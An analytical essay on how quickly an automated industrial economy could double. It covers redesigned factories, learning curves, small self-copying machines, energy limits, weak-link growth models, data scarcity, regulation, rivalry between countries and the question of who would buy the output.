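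## What could make automated industry grow faster

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, assuming machines replace workers but factories keep today's methods. He thinks redesigning production with known methods could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. Companies would also learn as they built more machines, though past learning curves give only a rough idea of how much that would help. Doubling in days or weeks would require very small machines or other technology that nobody has built.

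### Redesigning factories with known methods

A factory without workers needs no canteen, car park or payroll department. Binder removed every item in his tables that exists only for human workers. The largest saving came from removing offices completely, including the rent companies pay for them. He also took 10% off the cost of equipment that costs more because it has to accommodate people, such as trucks with cabs and process buildings with locker rooms. Accounting and management were harder to estimate because an automated company would still have to decide where to invest, and Binder calls his figure for these services crude.

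Machines could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly:

yearly cost = price × (return available elsewhere + share worn out each year)

Suppose a company can buy a $100,000 press that lasts ten years or a $60,000 press that does the same work but lasts three.

| Return available elsewhere | Yearly cost of the $100,000 press | Yearly cost of the $60,000 press |
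|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15,000 | $23,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $74,000 |

The durable press is the better choice at today's returns, but the flimsy one would be better in an economy where other machines earned 90% a year. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger after 30 years, so it would hardly matter whether a press from the first year still worked.

Some equipment can't get much lighter, because a foundation has to hold its load and a cable has to carry its current. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to estimate how much lighter each kind of equipment could get, and no measurements support those estimates.

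### Why a 1947 steel mill might be the better choice

Over the past seventy years, manufacturers have mostly made progress by replacing workers with machines. That made sense when labour was expensive, but a modern plant often needs more equipment for each tonne it makes as a result. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill that makes the same amount with five. The costs below are invented, except for the cost of a year of labour, which he puts at about $70,000 now and roughly 8% of that once robots and computing replace people. They are based on the assumption that 5% of the equipment wears out each year.

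| | 1947 mill | 2017 mill |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, or robots doing the same work | 50 | 5 |
| Value of equipment | $10 million | $15 million |
| **Today, with a 5% return** | | |
| Labour per year | $3.5 million | $0.35 million |
| Equipment per year | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $4.5 million | $1.85 million |
| **Automated economy, with a 90% return** | | |
| Labour per year | $0.28 million | $0.03 million |
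| Equipment per year | $9.5 million | $14.25 million |
| Total | $9.8 million | $14.3 million |

The modern mill costs less than half as much to run today, but the old mill would have a large advantage in the automated economy. Even if the return stayed at 5%, cheap labour alone would give the old mill a slight advantage.

Binder tested this with American input-output tables going back to 1947. If labour were free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 one. But the 1947 economy had no robots or AI chips to replace its workers, so he treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands. The 2017 island supplies robots and computing to the others, and the islands can trade products that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. An island that makes aluminium the 1972 way must also use 1972 construction methods and law firms.

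Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare. Binder could compare tonnes for some, such as metals, but for others, including most machinery, he had to compare sales adjusted for inflation, which is much less reliable because a 2017 machine tool can do things that a 1987 one couldn't.

The table shows the combined effect of the changes if plants run around the clock, owners reinvest everything, and builders need no permits and match the fastest construction times ever achieved.

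| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Today's, without anything for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| As above, plus older methods for products measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Today's, with every change except older methods | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for all 97 products, plus better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

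Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year. He is most confident about removing what human workers need and less confident about the savings from short-lived equipment. He also cautions against taking too seriously the fourth row's estimate of how far each industry would replace machines with cheap labour. That estimate uses a formula whose main number economists measured from small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90%. Better management adds little, because much of its benefit comes from saving labour that is already cheap.

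The 1.12 in the third row seems the best-supported figure for what known methods could do, since it depends least on guesses. Reaching it would still require owners to reinvest everything. With the saving formula and values used earlier, a maximum rate of 1 a year falls to 0.6 and a maximum of 2 falls to about 1.3, so the doubling time would be between 7 and 14 months.

Energy could cancel much of the gain from removing offices and other human needs if growth has to wait for solar farms. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that, before construction delays, switching to electricity from today's solar panels would cut the maximum growth rate without those needs from 1.15 a year to 0.48, which means doubling every 17 months.

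### How much would experience lower costs?

A learning curve describes how a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. Typically, the cost falls by about the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If it takes n doublings to halve the cost, then:

cost after one doubling = 2^(−1/n) × cost before

With n = 3, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.79, a fall of 21%.

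Forethought found no trustworthy data on robots, so it collected figures for other industries, mostly from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020).

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
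| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

Chips are a well-known exception. ARK Invest doesn't publish the data behind its figure. Agility's targets for Digit would halve the robot's cost about every 2.5 doublings, but the company hasn't met them yet.

Forethought reasons that if robots and other machines became twice as easy to make, their numbers would grow twice as fast. It expects that improvement to take between one and five doublings. The next table shows how many months each later doubling would take, starting from a doubling time of one year.

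| Doubling | Fast curve (n = 1) | Middle curve (n = 3) | Slow curve (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Third | 3 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Sixth | 0.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Total for 64-fold growth | 24 | 44 | 52 |

Without any learning, six doublings would take 72 months. Even the slow curve would therefore save well over a year.

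The fast curve can't continue for long. Its doubling times add up to no more than 24 months however many doublings there are, so the number of robots would become infinite at the end of the second year. Forethought ran into this problem when it extended the curves to the largest number of robots that sunlight could power. It assumed that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and would need 100 watts each, like a human body. This would power about 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. At that number, the doubling time would be a few days on the slow curve and a few hours on the middle one. On the fast curve it would be less than a second, which is impossible.

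Robots' learning curve probably matters less than Forethought's figures imply, because robots would be a small part of an automated economy's output. Cheaper buildings, machine tools and power plants would help far more. But their costs would probably fall more slowly, because these are mature products and the world would have to make an enormous number more to double the total ever made. Forethought acknowledges that equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

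Past experience curves may also be a poor guide because they record falls in total cost, much of which came from saving labour. American manufacturers gained experience between 1947 and 2017, yet the maximum rate at which the economy could have grown if labour were free fell by more than half. Companies would try harder to save on machinery once it was their main expense, but the curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

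Construction takes time too. Suppose costs fell to an eighth but the delay between paying for a plant and using it stayed at three months. By the earlier formula for delays, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to 2.7 rather than 1.5. Companies would also have less time to learn between doublings, because they would have to order new factories before finding the faults in the last ones.

### Would AI change the curve?

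AI might learn more from each machine that a factory builds. In a discussion of Forethought's note, one participant suggested that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much per robot. That equals 3.3 extra doublings of experience, which would cut costs by a little over half on the middle curve, after which costs would fall at the old pace. The industry would reach any given doubling time with a tenth as many robots.

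Another participant thought that AI would make the curve steeper. A modern engineer can design a rope bridge that holds the first time, while people without physics or precise measurements might fail a thousand times first. On this view, the advantage of a better mind grows as problems get harder. If AI halved costs every two doublings rather than every three, costs after ten doublings would be about 3% of the original level rather than 10%.

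A permanently steeper learning curve would require AI's advantage over people to keep growing without limit. AI might learn ten times as much per robot at first and thousands of times as much later, but it isn't obvious why the gap would keep widening. It could if designs eventually became too complex for people to improve while AI could still improve them, but human engineers haven't clearly reached that point with factories. A single large improvement therefore seems the safer assumption, though even that depends on how much of the learning comes from thinking and how much from running machines until they break.

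### Smaller machines, which nobody has built

A workshop that can make every machine it contains could copy itself five times as fast if it were shrunk to a fifth of its normal length, width and height. A cutting tool moving at its usual speed would cross a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. The smaller shop would make only 1/25 as much by weight each day, but it would weigh 1/125 as much, so its output relative to its own weight would be five times as high.

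Small objects also have more surface for their weight. Forethought points out that this lets them take in materials faster, much as a small animal or plant can. But a small furnace loses heat faster for the same reason, and a tiny gearbox needs finer tolerances than a large one.

An engineer who commented on Binder's calculation used this kind of scaling to estimate a doubling time of about five weeks. He started with a workshop that takes about a year to copy itself, then assumed that it ran day and night with shorter-lived equipment and that everything in it was five times smaller. Most of the small machines would make more small machines, while a few would build full-size goods. He said that some things, including ovens and electric motors, don't speed up in the same way, and described his analysis as much cruder than Binder's.

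Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast the best possible machines could reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought doubts that anything so simple could build complex machines, so it looks at animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Forethought suggests that tiny machines could copy themselves at a similar speed, then stop and build larger machines, following either a built-in rule or instructions from an AI system. An industry that doubled as fast as a rat population would grow about 400-fold in a year.

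Rats show that something complicated can copy itself quickly, but they don't make steel, chips or machine tools, and they eat food that other organisms have already made. A fairer industrial comparison might be a robot factory that receives unlimited finished motors and metal parts. Such a factory could also double much faster than the mines and mills that supplied it.

Plants are a better comparison in that respect, because they build themselves from sunlight, air, water and minerals. A commenter on Forethought's note cites duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a day or two, as evidence that solar panels could repay the energy used to make them in less than a year. But duckweed doesn't have to melt metal or send electricity to a factory. Binder makes a similar point about algae. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't form large, stable structures or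 carry energy over long distances.

### The physical speed limits

Forethought's interview with Binder in July 2026 also covered thermodynamic limits on growth. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the thin-film solar system described earlier, with batteries and a long power line, would have a payback time of about three and a half days instead of about ten if every material took only the minimum energy to make.

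Even perfect chemistry would therefore make this design only about three times faster. Some steps also take a fixed time. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in uneven spikes. A solar field that robots finish at sunset can't produce power until morning.

Very small machines would face the same limits whenever they had to store energy or send it long distances. Binder can't rule out that energy production could double every several days if the machines could do all their work where they produce the energy. Nobody has built such machines or the solar power system in his calculation, though that system relies on much less speculative technology.

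Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with fast energy production, but thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be slower because their supply chains are longer. If everything else doubled every six weeks while chips still took three months to make, chipmakers would have to start four times as many chips each day as the economy needed that day.

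## What could make the build-out slow or partial

Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that machines can do every job in industry and that people let them. If some jobs resist automation, or if rules, old habits or a lack of buyers keep robots out, growth could stay much closer to today's 2 or 3% a year. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed case for slow growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, they estimate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

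### Weak links

A house needs walls, plumbing and wiring. If robots put up walls for nothing, a builder still couldn't finish more houses than the electricians could wire. Wiring would be the weak link. Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy this way, with a formula that combines all its tasks:

output = (sum over tasks of amount^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little of another. At σ = 0 extra work doesn't help at all, while at σ = 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

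Now suppose machines can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share s of costs, while the amount of all other work stays the same. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of costs | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× |
| All cognitive work | one third | 1.19× | 1.5× |
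| Everything except one task in twenty | 95% | 3.6× | 20× |

(For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the paper gives 1.18, slightly less than its own formula does.)

The history of computing is consistent with this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s. Yet computing's share of American GDP is still below 5%, because its price fell so fast.

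Jones and Tonetti's full model also covers how automation proceeds over time. Companies give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people, and research speeds up as machines take over parts of it. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did each year. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

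If that continues, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The slow forecast has changed fairly little between versions of the work. In January, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti projected incomes 19% above trend by 2060, and Jones showed 15% in a talk in May. The measurements behind the forecast are much less reliable. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

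The model also holds investment at 20% of output, which matters a great deal for the comparison with Binder. At the start, capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. If machines did all the work in that economy, growth would be:

20% / 2.5 − 5% = 3% a year

50% / 2.5 − 5% = 15% a year

Even with full automation, growth would stay at 3% until machines improved or people invested more. Binder expects them to reinvest at least half, because extra machines would no longer need workers.

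Two blog posts dispute the model in other ways. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding up production. That seems right, since anyone who automated a scarce electrician's job would make a lot of money. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once humans no longer do any of the tasks, and predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. But these predictions rest partly on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks carries over to physical ones, which Brooks and others dispute.

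### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder accepts that some tasks might be hard to automate, but thinks this would matter less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 3.6-fold growth for the same case, because it keeps the amount of human work on the last task fixed. If every freed worker moved to that task, the amount of human work on it would rise twentyfold, and the formula would give 20 × 3.6, or 72-fold growth. Binder's figure is therefore low if workers can move to the last task and far too high if they can't.

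The next table shows how the limit depends on this. It assumes that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of the last task, and that industry doubles every 14 months.

| Freed workers who can do the remaining task | Limit on output | Time until growth reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20× | 5 years |
| Half | 10.5× | 4 years |
| One in ten | 2.9× | under 2 years |
| None | 1× | immediately |

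Workers would also have to change jobs very fast. The share doing the remaining task would double every 14 months, from 5% at the start to 80% after 56 months. In the last 14 months, 40% of the workforce would switch to it. High pay would attract people, and AI instructors would help, though AI advice didn't measurably help the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The remaining work might also be thousands of small jobs in different places, such as clearing a jam or checking a weld, rather than one trade that people could learn.

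How far output can rise also depends on which tasks are counted. On Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines already do 81% of all tasks. If people kept 5% of all tasks, the workers who now do the other 19% would move into that 5%, and output could rise only 3.8-fold.

But many of the tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't slow down a factory. Jones and Tonetti's examples are caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring and perhaps the deal matter much to industrial growth, and engineers could design new factories with wiring that robots can install.

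Physical output could grow very fast while GDP grew slowly. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that when inputs complement each other strongly, growth in total output converges to that of the slowest-growing input, which ends up with nearly all the income. For example, a country might have eight times as many steelworks as before but spend most of its money on nurses. Binder measures physical output and deliberately does not convert it into GDP, so some of his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about what to measure.

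### Could physical work lag by eighty years?

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. It builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers can do any job with enough computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Bara adds the assumption that physical work needs far more computing power than cognitive work.

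In the example, people work a billion hours a year, equal to about 500,000 full-time jobs. Replacing them would take:

cognitive work: 10^14 calculations an hour × 10^9 hours = 10^23 a year

physical work: 10^21 calculations an hour × 10^9 hours = 10^30 a year

Computing power starts at 10^22 calculations a year and grows continuously at a rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year:

ln(10^23 / 10^22) / 0.2 = 11.5 years

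ln(10^30 / 10^22) / 0.2 = 92.1 years

The gap of about 81 years depends on only two assumptions. One is that an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and the other is the growth rate:

gap = ln(cost ratio) / growth rate

The table varies both. Its last column uses Forethought's estimate that the AI thinking a dollar buys nearly triples every year.

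| Computing for physical work, relative to cognitive | 22% growth a year | Doubling every year | Nearly tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million times | 81 years | 23 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 23 years | 7 years | 4 years |

Bara cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 calculations for reasoning tasks and 10^15 to 10^18 calculations per second for dexterous robots. Taken at face value, these put the ratio of robot to reasoning computation anywhere from 100 to 10 million, so the example uses the top of the range. Current robot networks seem to need only about 10^14 calculations per second, which is below the lowest estimate for robots.

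The two dates are even less reliable. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means calculations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year. If the figure is per second, annual capacity is about 32 million times higher, because a year has about 32 million seconds, and computers could replace the example's physical workers in about six years.

Bara also considers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on computing power and is harder to dismiss. If no amount of computing can automate some necessary physical task, workers permanently keep a share of income, which is half in the simplest case. Such a weak link could exist if robots lacked a sense of touch.

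### Waiting for data

Lack of data could delay robots even if computing were plentiful. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, and sometimes at similar tasks. Robots that fold shirts all day would soon have plenty of data on shirts, but a pump repair needed twice a year would produce hardly any.

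In this model, automation can be quick at first but always slows down. If the stock of machines stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. With a simple power law, for example, a share of 20% after five years would fall to 10% after ten years and 5% after twenty, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. A few data-rich industries might automate while the rest of the economy still relied on people.

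Farboodi and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when owners can build more machines, even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the last. Extra machines do more work, which produces more data, which makes it worthwhile to build still more machines. They also find that wages stagnate in the long run.

Farboodi and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how long robots would take to automate physical work. It also treats data as a by-product of ordinary work, whereas robot companies already pay people to produce it. For example, a company that needed data on pump repairs could break and repair a pump a thousand times. In the model, when tasks complement each other, a planner would put more machines on tasks with little data than the market does, because companies ignore the value of their data to the rest of the economy. A government that wanted faster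 automation could pay to put more machines on those tasks.

### Old factories and new ones

Useful machines can take decades to spread. According to Jones, electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove all the machines, so their positions depended on the shaft. Electric motors could go anywhere, but owners got the full benefit only when they rearranged the whole factory. Robots could have the same problem. Putting a humanoid at an old workstation saves one person's wages, but redesigning the factory for robots could remove the need for that workstation.

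Industrial robots have also spread slowly. Factories use about five million of them, more than 60 years after the first was installed. Yearly installations would take six or seven years to double at the 2025 growth rate. Shipments of humanoid robots are growing faster, but few of these robots go to factories yet.

These cases may exaggerate the delay for much better robots, because the older machines were too expensive to program for small batches. Jones also mentions driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them. But for most of that time the cars weren't good enough to sell.

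Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He also calls a few years of delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Ignoring the delay is reasonable when predicting a date, but not when predicting how long physical automation takes once the AI exists, because a few years is as long as the whole first doubling in his model.

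A better reason to expect faster adoption is that a growing industry consists mostly of new plants. After three doublings, seven-eighths of its capacity would be new, built without rearranging an old factory. Adoption would therefore matter most in the first few years, when existing companies own almost all the machines.

### Permits, safety rules, unions and trade barriers

Permits would become a bigger problem as growth sped up. Suppose a factory's permits take 18 months, as they can for a large American fab. If industry doubled every 14 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold while each application was pending, so officials would always be reviewing plans for 1.4 times as much capacity as already existed. AI could help them read the applications, but holding hearings and inspecting sites would require far more staff or much simpler rules.

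Safety rules would matter most where robots work near people. A robot arm can stand behind a fence, and cutting its power stops it. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting its power in an emergency could make it fall on someone. Regulators might reasonably want years of evidence before allowing such robots on a crowded building site. A factory with no people in it could avoid most of these problems, but people would have to build the first such factories.

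Workers might also resist to protect their wages and political influence. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks citizens would lose much of their influence if machines filled both roles. Partial automation could strengthen unions for a while. If people did only one task in twenty but nothing worked without it, a strike by a small group could stop a whole industry.

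Trade barriers would slow some countries much more than others. If countries outside China had refused to buy Chinese humanoids for security reasons in the first half of 2026, they would have had fewer than 600 humanoids among them, by WAM's count. Makers outside China would have to double their output five times to replace the Chinese supply, which would take more than three years if output doubled every eight months. Cheap Chinese parts would be harder to replace than the finished robots.

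### Would competition between countries defeat restraint?

Binder thinks rules would slow the build-out but couldn't stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from trying. He points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and much of that could be weapons.

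The argument is strong against a permanent ban, but it relies on the claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. A small country couldn't make its own advanced chips, and only a few companies make the tools needed to produce them, so a handful of governments acting together could hold other countries back for years. Holding them back would get harder as chips piled up around the world or robots learned to work with simpler chips.

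Competition between countries hasn't yet made governments remove even much smaller obstacles. The United States, for example, has kept its slow permits for fabs even though builders in China finish fabs sooner. The stakes would be far higher with automated industry, but a government might not believe that until a rival was clearly ahead. Rivalry could also lead countries to block each other's robots, magnets and chips, which would slow every country's build-out.

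Even a temporary delay would matter. If rules halved a country's growth rate from 0.6 to 0.3 a year for two years, its industry would then be about 45% smaller than it would have been without them. The country could catch up later by dropping the rules, unless its rivals had used their lead to stop it.

### Who would buy the output?

Another objection is that people who had lost their wages couldn't buy what the robots made. Falling prices would help. If goods became ten times cheaper, someone whose income had halved could still buy five times as much as before. But someone with no income could buy nothing, so demand would depend heavily on who owned the machines and whether governments shared the proceeds.

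Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Industry would take about four to seven years to grow that much if it doubled every 14 to 26 months. He also expects people to want things that are too expensive now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. People could therefore use the output, but most of those who need it can't pay for it today.

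Demand from people who already have plenty might grow slowly. If consumers responded to prices as weakly as tasks substitute for each other in Jones and Tonetti's model, a 90% fall in the price of goods would only double the amount they bought:

10^0.3 = 2.0

Richer households would spend a fifth as much on goods as before and the rest on things that machines couldn't provide. Poorer households would probably respond much more strongly, because they still need homes, cars and appliances.

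Military orders don't depend on household incomes. In Binder's simple model of the transition, spending 1% of American GDP a year, or about $300 billion, on factories would be enough to double total output in under nine years. A government could justify that spending on defence grounds alone. But drones and shells don't make more machines, so if a government took half of industry's output as weapons, growth would slow about as much as if households consumed half.

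Investment could be the largest source of demand for several years, since a fast-growing industrial sector mostly sells machines to itself. Steelworks, for example, buy machines from companies that then buy more steel. This can continue only while investors expect to find customers eventually, so industry would be very sensitive to changes in their confidence. In the earlier example with two industries, machine plants sell $75 of every $100 of output to companies that are expanding. If those companies cut their planned growth by half, the plants would lose more than a third of their sales at once. A government that wanted the factories for their own sake could keep ordering through such a slump, but private investors probably wouldn't.
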